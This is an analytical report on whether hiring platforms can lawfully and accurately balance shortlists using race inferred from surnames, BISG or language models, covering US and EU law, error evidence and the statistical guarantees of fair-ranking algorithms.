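A platform that measures race needs to keep the results away from the people and software that choose candidates. CAPLAW's *New EEOC Technical Assistance on DEI in the Workplace* (2025) relays the EEOC's warning that asking applicants about race can suggest that the answers affect selection. The records can also become evidence. The EEOC has sued to obtain years of hiring files from Harvard, including applicants' demographic data, according to The Harvard Crimson's *EEOC Doubles Down on Faculty Hiring Subpoena, Opposes Harvard’s Discovery Request* (2026).

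Whether the platform may legally correct a gap depends partly on when it acts. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court held that this was racial discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the Court left employers free to consider, before giving a test, how to make it fair to all groups. It is therefore much safer to drop a question that doesn't predict job performance from next year's test than to rescore this year's applicants. Trying 10 scoring formulas on the current pool and keeping the one with the most balanced result is closer to what New Haven did.

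### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires some of this measurement. It bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each racial group and divides it by the highest group rate to get an "impact ratio".

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's official FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), rules out inferred or imputed demographic data, so an auditor cannot use surnames to fill in missing race data. A published audit must instead state how many people it left out because their race or another category was unknown, the National Law Review reports. For the platform in the opening example, that would be all 1,000 people. The department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) allows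 test data in some cases where an employer lacks suitable records of its own.

The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require anyone to be selected. But an auditor with true race records would find large gaps between groups in a perfectly balanced shortlist, because the audit compares each group's chance of a place rather than its number of places. The next table shows the ratios for the opening example (own calculation).

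| Group | Impact ratio, equal representation | Impact ratio, proportional representation |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Hispanic | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Black | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| Asian | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. By that standard, equal representation disadvantages three of the four groups, two of which the platform probably meant to help.

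### European data protection and AI law

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies. This restricts estimating race from names, whether the estimates are used for selection or for audits.

The EU's restriction on using special-category data also covers inferred information. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the restriction applied to publishing the name of an official's partner, because the name could reveal the official's sexual orientation. In 2024 it treated online pharmacy orders as health data even when the customer would only probably take the medicine. By that reasoning, a race probability computed from a surname is special-category data despite its uncertainty. Explicit consent is one exception to the restriction, but a job applicant may not feel free to refuse.

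*Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) examines the resulting conflict between discrimination law, which gives organisations a reason to look for bias, and data protection law, which limits the information they need to find it. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 let developers of "high-risk" AI systems process special categories of data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. Most recruitment tools fall into the high-risk category.

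The Digital Omnibus on AI replaced that provision with a new Article 4a, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The exception now covers the developers and professional users of any AI system. The European Commission had wanted to let them process the data whenever "necessary", but legislators restored the test of "strictly necessary", according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The EU's data protection authorities had asked for the stricter test in January. The main duties for high-risk systems have moved to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, but a recruiter can already use the exception.

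The conditions in Article 4a suit an audit much better than continuing selection by race. The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It may not pass the sensitive data to anyone else, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. A platform that balances every shortlist would need new race estimates for every pool of applicants and would never finish the correction. Article 4a permits correction as well as detection, so a platform could argue that adjusting a biased ranking qualifies. It would be much harder to argue that selecting equal numbers from a racially unequal pool qualifies, because an unequal result from such a pool need not come from bias.

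A separate proposal would amend the GDPR itself. It was still going through the legislative process in July, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

Even a European platform with permission to process racial data would need a defence for using the data to choose candidates. An EU directive from 2000 forbids racial discrimination in access to employment but lets countries adopt measures that compensate for disadvantages linked to race. The Court of Justice has been more receptive than American agencies to the argument that a shortlist differs from a job. In 2000 it accepted a German state's rule that, where women were under-represented, public employers had to interview at least as many qualified women as men, or all the qualified women who applied. It reasoned that the rule gave women an extra opportunity and did not dictate who got the job. A private platform acting on its own guesses about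 race would have a weaker defence, because the German rule was set by legislation and concerned sex, which employers knew.

### The rules applied to 25 places per group

For the platform that wants 25 candidates from each group, the rules come to this as of December 2026:

| Rule | Measuring disparities | Choosing 25 from each group |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Allowed if kept apart from selection | Almost certainly unlawful |
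| 2023 admissions ruling | No ban on counting by race | Rules out the equivalent in university admissions |
| 2025 Justice Department guidance | Does not ban measurement | Treats racial minimums and proxies as unlawful, but does not bind courts |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Requires audits, without inferred race | No limit, but the audit would show large gaps |
| GDPR | Restricted, even with inferred race | Restricted, even with inferred race |
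| AI Act, Article 4a | Allowed where strictly necessary | Probably not covered |
| EU directive on racial equality | No ban on measurement | Unlawful unless it qualifies as a compensating measure |

In the United States, replacing labels with expected counts or switching to a proportional target would not overcome the objection, because a candidate's chances would still depend on estimated race. The platform can choose candidates by job-related scores, audit the results separately and improve the test for later applicants. A European platform can do the same if it meets the conditions for processing the data.

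Many other uses of these algorithms fall outside employment law. Mehrotra and Vishnoi tested theirs on image-search results for occupations, where no applicant loses a job because the pictures are more varied. The first objection is much weaker there, but the second still applies to any system that guesses the race of the people in the pictures.

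## How well surnames predict race in a given pool of candidates

Anyone willing to use inferred race still has to decide whether the estimates are accurate enough. The expected-count method needs probabilities that are right on average for the people it selects, but Ghosh and colleagues doubt that anyone can put a limit on an inference tool's errors.

The probabilities can fail in four ways. The applicants may differ from the population the census counted. The errors may vary with income or education. The same errors may affect many candidates at once, so they don't cancel out. And the probabilities may not account for the score used to select candidates.

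### How often the labels are right

Most of the evidence concerns most-likely labels, because a label is easy to mark right or wrong. In *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, Argyle and Barber (2024) compared the race that voters in Florida and North Carolina had reported with labels from a version of BISG that used surname, census tract and party registration. The labels were wrong for about 15% of voters in each state, but error rates varied widely between racial groups. The table shows how many members of each group were labeled correctly and how many of the labels for that group were correct (the second figure was calculated for this report from the error rates and group sizes).

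| Group | Members labelled correctly, Florida | Labels that are right, Florida | Members labelled correctly, North Carolina | Labels that are right, North Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 93% | 87% | 93% | 88% |
| Black | 67% | 79% | 66% | 79% |
| Hispanic | 85% | 82% | 76% | 60% |
| Asian | 53% | 57% | 66% | 52% |

Surnames alone do slightly worse than BISG. In a set of local elected officials whose race researchers had verified, about 65% were white, so calling everyone white would have been right about 65% of the time. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, gives these results for the officials:

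| Method | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Surname only | 81.9% |
| BISG | 84.5% |
| Fully Bayesian BISG | 85.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, full name | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, full name and city | 90.4% |

Fully Bayesian BISG, which Kosuke Imai and colleagues introduced in 2022, allows for errors in the census surname counts. Here it improved on ordinary BISG by less than one percentage point. Gemini 3 Flash, a low-cost language model from Google, had no special training for the task.

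Dasanaike also tested language models on 10,000 voters from each of the same two states, 2,500 from each racial group. BISG used the surname and county, while Gemini, the best of the six models, used the full name and county. The next table shows the share of each group that each method labelled correctly.

| Group | BISG, Florida | Gemini, Florida | BISG, North Carolina | Gemini, North Carolina |
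|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 86.8% | 88.4% | 85.0% | 84.4% |
| Black | 48.8% | 81.7% | 53.1% | 80.0% |
| Hispanic | 88.8% | 92.3% | 77.0% | 84.9% |
| Asian | 48.5% | 72.8% | 60.5% | 84.5% |
| All | 68.2% | 83.8% | 68.9% | 83.5% |

BISG did much worse on Black and Asian voters than on white ones, so a sample with equal numbers from each group understates its accuracy in most pools. If the Florida figures held in the opening example's pool of 1,000 applicants, BISG would label about 81% correctly and Gemini about 87% (own calculation). A county is also a much coarser location than the census tract that Argyle and Barber used.

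First names account for much of Gemini's lead. In Florida it labelled 69.7% of voters correctly from the surname alone, 76.0% from surname and county, and 82.8% from the full name without location. A platform that has names but no addresses should therefore use first names too. But the gain may be smaller in a mostly white pool, since Gemini did no better with officials' full names than the older method did with their surnames.

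The models also returned one label per person, but the expected-count method needs probabilities. A platform could measure how often each label is right and use that as the probability, but it would need a sample of people whose race it knows. The labels also depend on the wording of the prompt. Six versions gave accuracies from 75.7% to 81.3% on a smaller set of Florida voters.

### Wrong labels and right probabilities

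Figures like these, which are often cited against using inferred race at all, measure how often labels are wrong, and a label can be wrong even when the probability behind it is right. In the mostly white neighbourhood from the BISG example, a Smith has a 9% chance of being Black. If nine of every 100 Smiths there are Black, that probability is exactly right, but the most likely label is wrong for all nine.

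The evidence on the probabilities themselves is more mixed. Chasalow and colleagues found that averaging BISG probabilities estimated the racial makeup of Florida's electorate with an average error of 1.0 percentage point per racial category, compared with 2.3 for counting labels. But Dong and colleagues found that the probabilities in a commercial voter file were too low for Black voters, and the tools Mehrotra and Vishnoi used on chess players were badly overconfident.

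Estimating the racial totals of a whole electorate is also an easy test, because errors in opposite directions cancel. A shortlist is a small and unusual part of its pool, so the errors among the people on it may all be in the same direction.

### When applicants differ from the census population

The reliability of a Hispanic label depends on how much of the population is Hispanic, as the first table shows. BISG correctly labelled most Hispanic voters in both Florida and North Carolina. But its Hispanic labels were right 82% of the time in Florida, where 17% of voters are Hispanic, and only 60% of the time in North Carolina, where 3% are. When a group is small, mislabelling even a small share of everyone else produces many false members relative to the real ones.

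*How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) found the same instability with a much larger dataset. It describes machine-learning models trained on more than 26 million voters from four states and tested on voters from other states. These models classified individuals more accurately than BISG, but the performance of every method varied substantially between states and neighbourhoods.

Applicants for one job are a narrower group than a state's voters. Suppose a job's applicants are 80% white, 8% Hispanic, 4% Black and 8% Asian. If people of the same race are equally likely to apply whatever their surname, the platform can correct each probability by multiplying it by the racial group's share of the pool, dividing by the group's share of the national population and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A Smith's chance of being Black then falls from 23% to 8% (own calculation). A platform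 that used the national figure would expect about three times too high a share of the Smiths in this pool to be Black.

The correction requires the pool's racial make-up, which the platform doesn't know. The surnames provide some evidence of it, since a pool with few Black applicants will have few people named Washington. This inference works only if the assumption about who applies is roughly true.

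Rare surnames are also difficult because they may be missing from the census list. When a name is missing, BISG relies entirely on the racial make-up of the neighbourhood, as *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) explains. A platform without addresses can use only an average. The paper instead represents each name as a list of numbers, called an embedding, that places similar names close together. A model can then learn from listed names to estimate race for unlisted ones.

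Name-list BISG, which Chasalow and colleagues describe in a paper dated November 2026, does not use the census surname table. It starts from a list of typical surnames for each group, which a language model can write. A second model scores every name by how much it resembles the names on each list. These scores ignore how common each group is, so they are not race probabilities. For example, the list of Asian surnames includes Lee, but most Florida voters named Lee are white or Black.

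To get probabilities, the method sorts names into clusters and compares how common each cluster is in places with different populations. Suppose one town is 80% Black and another is 20% Black, and a certain cluster of names covers 5% of people in the first and 2% in the second. If b is the share of Black people with such names and c is the share of everyone else, then:

0.8b + 0.2c = 0.05

0.2b + 0.8c = 0.02

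The solution is b = 0.06 and c = 0.01. In a pool that is 12% Black, a person with one of these names therefore has a 45% chance of being Black (own calculation):

0.12 × 0.06 ÷ (0.12 × 0.06 + 0.88 × 0.01) = 0.45

Chasalow and colleagues found that the method was about as accurate and as well calibrated as standard BISG on the Florida and North Carolina voter files. They also used it where no name table exists, including for religious sects in Lebanon. It could help a platform that needs finer categories than the census offers, such as separate groups for Chinese and Japanese applicants. But it assumes that name and place are unrelated among people of the same group, and its calibration on voters may not carry over to job applicants.

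### Errors that follow income

Argyle and Barber's main finding is that BISG's error rate varies with race and neighborhood income. BISG mislabeled nearly all Black voters in the wealthiest census tracts and about half of those in tracts with a median income of $50,000 to $60,000. It mislabeled White voters most often in the poorest tracts. For Asian voters, the error rate was around 50% at every income level.

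The cause is how BISG combines surname and neighbourhood. Many Black and white Americans share surnames such as Brown and Johnson, so BISG relies heavily on neighbourhood to tell them apart and tends to mislabel those whose race differs from that of most of their neighbours. Hispanic and Asian surnames are more distinctive, so neighbourhood matters less.

A platform with only names avoids this problem but still faces others. Argyle and Barber found that women from minority groups are especially hard to classify by race. They attribute this to women changing their surnames after marriage and to differences between groups in how often people marry someone of another race.

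These errors can make a gap between groups look larger or smaller. In North Carolina, the median tract income was $62,002 for voters who reported their race as white and $48,435 for those who reported it as Black. With BISG labels, the figures were $62,273 and $41,193, which widened the gap from about $13,600 to about $21,100 (own calculation). The labels missed many of the Black voters in richer areas.

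In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) explain why errors of this kind are hard to remove. They studied audits that include a race label in a regression, the usual tool for comparing prices or decisions after allowing for other factors. As in simpler audits, wrong labels mix the groups together, which by itself shrinks the measured gap between them.

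But Xin and colleagues also matched North Carolina voters to car insurance premiums in their postcode areas and found that labelling errors varied with an area's racial make-up and economic conditions. The errors remained correlated with premiums even after the usual statistical controls, so the estimated gap could come out too small or too large. Earlier mortgage studies that they review also found errors in both directions.

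More information can reduce the problem. Argyle and Barber fed the BISG probabilities into a second model along with age, sex and neighbourhood data, and trained it on Florida voters to put more weight on identifying minorities. In North Carolina, the share of Black voters who were mislabelled fell from 34.1% to 27.1%, while the share of white voters who were mislabelled rose from 6.9% to 8.3%. The estimated income gap was about $16,000, much closer to the true gap.

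Income matters for a shortlist because it is often related to the score. If a recruiter's ratings favour people from richer areas, the Black applicants with the best ratings will often be those to whom BISG gives a high probability of being white. Those probabilities may still be right for their names and addresses, but these applicants will add little to the expected count of Black candidates.

### Errors that candidates share

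The expected-count method tolerates uncertainty about individuals because the errors tend to cancel out over a long list. This depends on an assumption in Mehrotra and Celis that, given the probabilities, knowing one candidate's race does not help predict another's.

Real applicants may break this assumption. Relatives who refer each other often share both a surname and a race. More importantly, everyone in the pool saw the same advertisement. If a recruiter advertises at a historically Black college, the national surname table will understate the chance of being Black for nearly every applicant.

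Suppose a platform shortlists 100 people, each with a 25% chance of being Black. If the outcomes are independent, the shortlist will usually include between 16 and 34 Black people. Now suppose the 25% is only an average across many jobs, and the true chance is 15% for half the jobs and 35% for the rest. A shortlist will then tend to include about 15 or about 35 Black people, depending on the job.

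Choosing more people doesn't solve this. With 1,000 places, the number would usually be between 223 and 277 if outcomes were independent, but close to either 150 or 350 with the shared error (own calculations). Checking calibration across all jobs combined would not reveal the problem, because the two kinds of job average to exactly 25%.

### Probabilities that ignore the score

As the earlier example of the top-scoring Smiths showed, a surname table can be right for a pool as a whole and wrong for the people at the top of it. Suppose a surname gives a 50% chance of belonging to group A, and a high score is twice as common in A as in the rest of the pool. If surname and score are unrelated among people of the same group, the chance for a high scorer with that surname is:

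0.5 × 2 ÷ (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.67

A platform that picks 100 such people will count 50 members of A when there are about 67. The size of the error depends on how well the name predicts race (own calculation; the last three starting figures come from the census tables).

| Surname and group | Chance from surname alone | High scores twice as common in the group | High scores half as common in the group |
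|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative name, group A | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Smith, Black | 23% | 37% | 13% |
| Washington, Black | 87% | 93% | 77% |
| Xiong, Asian | 98% | 99% | 96% |

The score hardly changes the estimate of race for someone named Xiong, but changes it a lot for someone named Smith. The problem is therefore worst when telling Black and white applicants apart, because so many of them share surnames.

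A moderate difference in average scores can produce a ratio of two between the groups' pass rates. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve and the averages differ by half a standard deviation, about 10% of the lower-scoring group and 22% of the higher-scoring group pass a cutoff set 1.28 standard deviations above the lower average. If the cutoff is strict enough that only 1% of the lower-scoring group pass, the ratio is more than three (own calculation). The surname table therefore becomes less reliable as the shortlist becomes more selective.

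Averaging over many surnames doesn't remove the error. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, a paper on finding racial proxies in lending data, Sharma (2026) points out that calibrated estimates such as BISG's pull a group's apparent share of any part of the data towards its overall share. Suppose half the pool belongs to group A. Half the applicants have surnames that give an 80% chance of belonging to A, and the other half have surnames that give a 20% chance. If high scores are again twice as common in A, then A makes up 67% of the high scorers, but their surname probabilities average only 56% (own calculation).

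### Skewed probabilities in the image-search experiment

The 2021 surname experiment could not test most of these failures. Mehrotra and Celis drew each simulated candidate's race from the same probabilities they gave the algorithm, so the probabilities were right for the pool and no errors were shared across candidates.

Mehrotra and Celis's image-search experiment was a harder test. It used Google's top 100 image results for each of 96 occupations. A program estimated from each face how likely the person was to be a man or a woman, and they calibrated its estimates on images from all the occupations. They then ran the selection only on the 41 occupations in which at least 80% of the images showed the same gender.

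That change of pool skews the probabilities. If the calibration images were half men and half women, a face given a 50% chance of being a woman's would have only a 20% chance in an occupation where 80% of the images show men. A face given a 99% chance would still have a 96% chance (own calculation).

The task was to choose 100 of 500 images so that half of those chosen went against the stereotype for their occupation, such as a woman in a job where most images show men. Choosing by search rank alone gave a fairness score of 0.48, or a split of 76 to 24. The expected-count method reached 0.86, or 57 to 43. A version that used only the average reliability of each gender label reached 0.79.

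The method can therefore still work when the probabilities are wrong, and in this case it removed most of the imbalance. But the errors probably reduced the balance somewhat. If the probabilities had been right and the expected numbers equal, the average score would have been about 0.92 or higher, with only chance causing imbalance (own calculation).

The method probably did well partly because faces are usually strong evidence of gender, so most of the probabilities would have been close to 0 or 1 and would change little with a different pool. Distinctive Hispanic and Asian surnames are also strong evidence of race, but surnames that Black and white Americans share are weaker evidence. The image result is therefore a poor guide to how well the method would balance those two groups.

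### Fair to the label, unfair to the group

A result that is fair between inferred racial labels may not be even roughly fair between the groups those labels stand for, though some users of inferred race hope it will be. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*. They suspect that specialists already knew the general result, but they could not find a published proof.

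Both examples have two groups of equal size, here called A and B, and each person's group is predicted from the score alone. In the first, 80% of group A have scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the other 20% score between 0.75 and 1. In group B, 60% score between 0.5 and 0.75 and 40% between 0.75 and 1. The most likely group is A for anyone scoring up to 0.5 and B for everyone else.

To make the labels equal, the method adds 0.3 to the score of everyone labelled A and subtracts 0.2 from the score of everyone labelled B. The adjusted scores are then spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.8 under both labels. A recruiter who takes everyone above 0.55 selects exactly half the people under each label, but 60% of the actual members of group A and only 40% of group B. The gap arises because the members of A who are mislabelled as B all have very high scores, so they all pass.

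The second example uses a rule that is fair when applied to the true groups. Scores in A are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and those in B from 0.5 to 1. The rule converts a score s to 0.75s + 0.25 for members of A and 1.5s − 0.5 for members of B, so half of each group scores above the passing mark of 0.625. With most-likely labels, everyone whose original score is above 0.5 counts as B and needs an original score of 0.75 to pass. Half of group B still pass, but only a quarter of group A do.

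Both examples depend on errors that are related to the score. In the first, one in six people labelled B really belongs to A, but among those scoring above 0.75 the share is one in three. A platform that used the average reliability of each label would estimate that 50% of the people selected belong to A, while one whose probabilities took the score into account would get the true figure of 60% (own calculation). The counterexamples are therefore a strong argument against labels and against probabilities that ignore the score, but not against probabilities that are right for each name and score.

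### A test for one employer

An employer needs self-reported race from a sample of its own applicants to judge whether the estimates are accurate enough, because published accuracy figures describe voters or officials. It should survey past applicants, who have nothing to gain from a false answer, and ask everyone in the sample the same question.

Even an employer that only wants to audit its selections needs a sample of people whose race is known. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, showed that audits of online advertising can miss an imbalance if they ignore errors in inferred race. Their correction uses error rates measured on such a sample.

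The central comparison is between the number of people from each group that the probabilities predict and the number who report belonging to it. Making it for different sets of applicants helps to show which failure is to blame:

| Applicants compared | Likely cause if the numbers disagree |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the sample | The pool differs from the census population |
| Those the method would shortlist | The probabilities ignore the score, if they are right for the whole sample |
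| Richer and poorer areas, or men and women, separately | Errors follow income or sex |
| Each job or recruitment round separately | Candidates for the same job share errors |

The second row matters most. The employer should run the expected-count method on past pools and compare the numbers for everyone the method would have chosen, not just the top scorers. The method favors candidates with a high estimated probability of belonging to a scarce group, so it is more likely to pick people whose probability is overestimated.

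About 300 such people would be enough to find a serious error. If the probabilities predict 75 Black people among them, the true number will rarely differ by more than 15 through chance alone (own calculation), so a count of 45 would show that the estimates are wrong. If one applicant in 10 makes the shortlist, a plain random sample would need about 3,000 applicants to include 300 who make it. Sampling the likely choices more heavily would reduce that number.

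The main weakness of asking applicants their race is that some won't answer. Employers can compare the surnames of those who answered and those who didn't to see whether, for example, applicants with typically Hispanic names were less willing to reply, but this can't show whether Black applicants named Smith were less willing than white applicants named Smith.

The sample is also useful for auditing a selection that ignores inferred race. In the earlier example of shortlisting rates for likely and unlikely Black applicants, the true gap was between 3.6 and 10 points. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2024) shows when two such figures are lower and upper limits on the true gap. The lower figure comes from weighted averages, and the higher one comes from a regression of the outcome on the probability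 that an applicant is Black.

An auditor has to check in the sample whether Black applicants do worse than other applicants with the same probability of being Black, and whether applicants with a higher probability do worse than those of the same race with a lower one. If both hold, the true gap lies between the two figures. In tests on voting and criminal justice data, this method gave limits up to 5.5 times tighter than earlier methods.

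The limits may not hold for a shortlist in which candidates get a bonus for a high probability. The bonus can make the second answer no even though bias in the scores keeps the first answer yes. An employer that balances by expected counts therefore has to rely on the direct comparison.

If the predicted and reported numbers agree for would-be shortlists in several recruitment rounds, the doubts about calibration no longer apply to that employer. If they disagree, the employer can correct the probabilities with half of the sample and repeat the comparison on the other half. If the corrected probabilities also fail that comparison, the employer should not use them to balance its shortlists.

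## What can be promised about a single shortlist

Even correct probabilities leave the racial make-up of a particular shortlist uncertain. If 100 chosen candidates each have a 25% chance of being Black, such shortlists will include 25 Black people on average, but any one of them may include 19 or 32. Ghosh and colleagues raised this objection to selecting with probabilities, and it has also come up in neighbouring fields. *Robust Fair Clustering with Group Membership Uncertainty Sets* (2024), on dividing data into clusters that each contain a fair mix of people, calls a mix that is right only on average a weak guarantee.

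*Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026), a paper on sharing out goods that arrive one at a time, distinguishes fairness on average from the stronger promises of fairness with high probability and fairness in every possible outcome. A platform that infers race from names can't promise balance in every outcome, because unless the names are conclusive, a shortlist always has some tiny chance of including no Black candidates. The platform may still be able to promise that every group will almost certainly get some minimum number of places. How close that minimum comes to 25 depends on the length of the list and how much the names reveal. We assume for now that the probabilities are calibrated and that one candidate's race gives no information about another's.

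### The 2021 guarantee in numbers

Mehrotra and Celis point out that a method that meets its limits only on average could miss them badly every time, if the errors cancel out over many uses. Their theorem therefore bounds how far the true counts in a single shortlist can be from the limits, but the bound is too loose to help with a shortlist of ordinary length.

Take four groups, 100 places and a 5% chance of failure. The theorem then gives:

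16 × exp(−δ² × 100 ÷ 3) = 0.05, so δ ≈ 0.42

permitted violation = 4 + 2δ × 100 ≈ 87 places

A group with a target of 25 could have no places or all 100 without violating this guarantee, so the theorem does not constrain the platform's shortlist. With 10,000 places, δ falls to about 0.042, and a group with a target of 2,500 could miss it by up to about 836 places. Guaranteeing that every group is within 10% of its target would require a shortlist of about 111,000 people (own calculations).

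Most of this looseness comes from the proof. The theorem's failure probability covers its guarantees on both utility and balance. For balance alone the probability is half as large, which lowers the bound from 87 places to 82. Rounding and the slack in the expected counts account for 43 of those, so the bound is 39 if the expected counts are exactly 25. The proof also allows for a group whose expected count is as high as 100, and using 25 instead halves the bound to about 20. If every candidate has a 25% chance of belonging to each group, using the exact probabilities lowers it to 11 (own calculation).

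### How far one shortlist strays

A platform can calculate the likely range of a group's true count from the probabilities of the people it chose. If candidates are independent, the variance of the count is the sum of q(1 − q) over the shortlist, where q is each person's chance of belonging to the group. The standard deviation is the square root of that variance, and for about 95% of shortlists the true count is within two standard deviations of the expected count.

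If each of the 100 people on a shortlist has a 25% chance of belonging to each of four groups, a group's count has a variance of 100 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 18.75 and a standard deviation of 4.3. The count is between 17 and 33 on about 95% of shortlists, but on about one shortlist in six at least one of the four groups falls outside that range. The platform could promise every group at least 16 places and keep that promise at least 95% of the time (own calculations).

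The range is narrower when names indicate race more reliably. In the next table, the platform fills 25 places for each of the four groups with people who probably belong to that group. Each person has the stated chance of belonging to the intended group, and the remaining probability is split equally among the other three (own calculation).

| Chance of belonging to the intended group | Range for one group, 95% of lists | Minimum for all four groups, 95% of lists | Average fairness score |
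|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17–33 | 16 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 17–33 | 16 | 0.90 |
| 70% | 18–32 | 17 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 21–29 | 20 | 0.95 |
| 98% | 23–27 | 23 | 0.98 |

Moderately informative names hardly narrow the range that a platform can promise for a single shortlist. If each candidate has a 50% chance of belonging to the intended group, the platform can promise no more than if the names gave no information. The range becomes much narrower only when that chance reaches around 90%.

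The last column also helps interpret the surname experiment, where the expected-count method averaged 0.89. That is slightly below the score that chance alone would produce if names were completely uninformative. Surnames do carry information, so chance can't explain the whole shortfall. A likely cause is that the probabilities ignored the simulated incomes, which differed by race.

Real surnames don't fit any single row of the table, because Hispanic and Asian names are often distinctive, while Black and white Americans share many surnames. Suppose a platform can choose 25 Hispanic and 25 Asian candidates with near certainty, and fills the other 50 places with people who are equally likely to be Black or white. The shortlist will then usually have between 18 and 32 Black candidates, almost as wide a range as with uninformative names, and any shortfall in Black candidates will be filled by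 white candidates (own calculation).

The expected-count method does not account for this spread. 25 people who are certainly Black add as much to the expected count as 100 people who each have a 25% chance of being Black. A platform that cares about single lists could also cap the variance. Each candidate adds a fixed q(1 − q) to the variance, so the cap is a sum like the other constraints and makes the program no harder to solve. But the cap would count against anyone with an uninformative surname, such as Smith. Self-reports reduce the spread without that penalty, since a person whose race the platform knows adds nothing to the variance. If 50 of the 100 people in the table's first row had stated their race and the expected count were still 25, the range would narrow to 19–31 (own calculation).

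### Limits at every position of a ranking

Many platforms show employers a ranked list, and a recruiter who reads from the top may never reach the hundredth name. Even if the whole list is balanced, its first page may not be. If the first page shows 10 candidates, each with a 25% chance of belonging to each of four groups, at least one group will be missing about 22% of the time (own calculation). Mehrotra and Celis suggest applying their method page by page, but the guarantee then depends on the length of the first page, which makes it even weaker.

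Mehrotra and Vishnoi went further in 2022 and set limits at every position. Among the first k candidates, a group may have at most U places, where U is a quarter of k for four equal groups. They show that letting groups exceed U by the same percentage at every position can't work. For example, suppose there are two groups and everyone has an even chance of belonging to either. Half the time, the first two people on the list belong to the same group, which then has twice its limit of one place. Neither reordering the candidates nor choosing the order at random changes that chance.

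Their slack therefore gets smaller further down the list. For a ranking of n people from p groups, with an accepted failure chance f, it is:

slack at position k = 12 × ln(2np ÷ f) × √(1 ÷ U)

If the groups have different limits, U is the smallest of them. Because U grows in proportion to k, the percentage slack shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the position. The slack at position 100 is half the percentage it is at position 25, but it covers twice as many places.

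The theorem also lets the platform choose a constant c greater than 1. With c = 4, the program lets each expected count exceed its limit by three-quarters of the slack. Then, with probability at least 1 − f, no true count exceeds its limit by more than four times the slack at any position. The ranking is also worth at least as much as any other that, with the same probability, exceeds no limit by more than twice the slack.

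They then prove that no method can do much better. If the slack at some position is 100% or less and also below

√(ln(1 ÷ 4f) ÷ 2U)

there are pools for which no ranking can keep the promise. The proof covers cases where some group's limit is at most a quarter of the places, so for equal representation it needs four or more groups. It uses a pool in which all the candidates have identical probabilities. The order then makes no difference and chance alone decides the counts. The result doesn't rule out tighter promises for a pool with more telling names.

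This minimum also shrinks in proportion to 1/√U, so Mehrotra and Vishnoi describe their guarantee as optimal up to logarithmic factors. Those factors and the guarantee's constants are very large in practice. The next table gives the figures for the last position of a 25-person ranking with four groups and a 5% chance of failure, where each group's limit is 6.25 places (own calculation).

| Basis | Slack | Places one group may take, out of 25 |
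|---|---|---|
| Slack used in their experiments | 2% | 6.4, as an expected count |
| Impossibility result | 36% | No method can promise less than 8.5 for every pool |
| Exact probabilities, identical candidates | 76% | 11 |
| Their tighter formula for limits that grow with position | Over 160% | Over 16 |
| Main theorem | Over 3,900% | Over 250 |

The bound in the main theorem would allow a group 10 times as many places as the list contains. Under this formula, a ranking would need about 28 million positions for the slack at the last position to fall to 10%. The impossibility result rules out a 10% guarantee only for rankings shorter than about 320 positions (own calculations). The slack shrinks in the same way in both theorems, but they leave a very wide range for how large it has to be.

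For their experiments, Mehrotra and Vishnoi replaced the formula with a rule of thumb, √(1 ÷ U) ÷ 20. At position 25 this is about 2,000 times smaller than the theorem's slack. A ranking that meets the tighter limits also meets the looser ones, so the theorem's guarantee about balance still applies, but its guarantee about utility does not. The good scores in those experiments, including the best result on the chess players, are evidence that the method works on such data, but not that the guarantee is useful at that length.

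### Balanced on average and lopsided every time

As with shortlists, the relaxed version of the ranking program can give several candidates part of the same position, and the platform has to turn those fractions into a real list. If it treats each fraction as a separate probability, it could put one person in two positions or two people in the same position.

A more promising method is to write the fractional ranking as a weighted mix of real rankings, which is always possible, and draw one of them at random, but the ranking drawn can still be unbalanced. Mehrotra and Vishnoi give an example. Suppose the best woman and the best man each get half of first place, the second-best woman and man each get half of second place, and so on. A coin toss between a list of only women and a list of only men is one way to produce that mix. The lists are perfectly balanced on average, but every list the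 platform shows contains only one sex.

A "dependent rounding" algorithm by Chekuri, Vondrák and Zenklusen turns the mix of rankings into a single list that usually has close to the fractional number from each group. It starts with one ranking from the mix and merges the others into it one at a time. The theoretical guarantee is weak. The platform picks a number d greater than 2, and the method may lose a fraction 1/d of the utility, plus a smaller amount, and the proof multiplies the slack by 40d.

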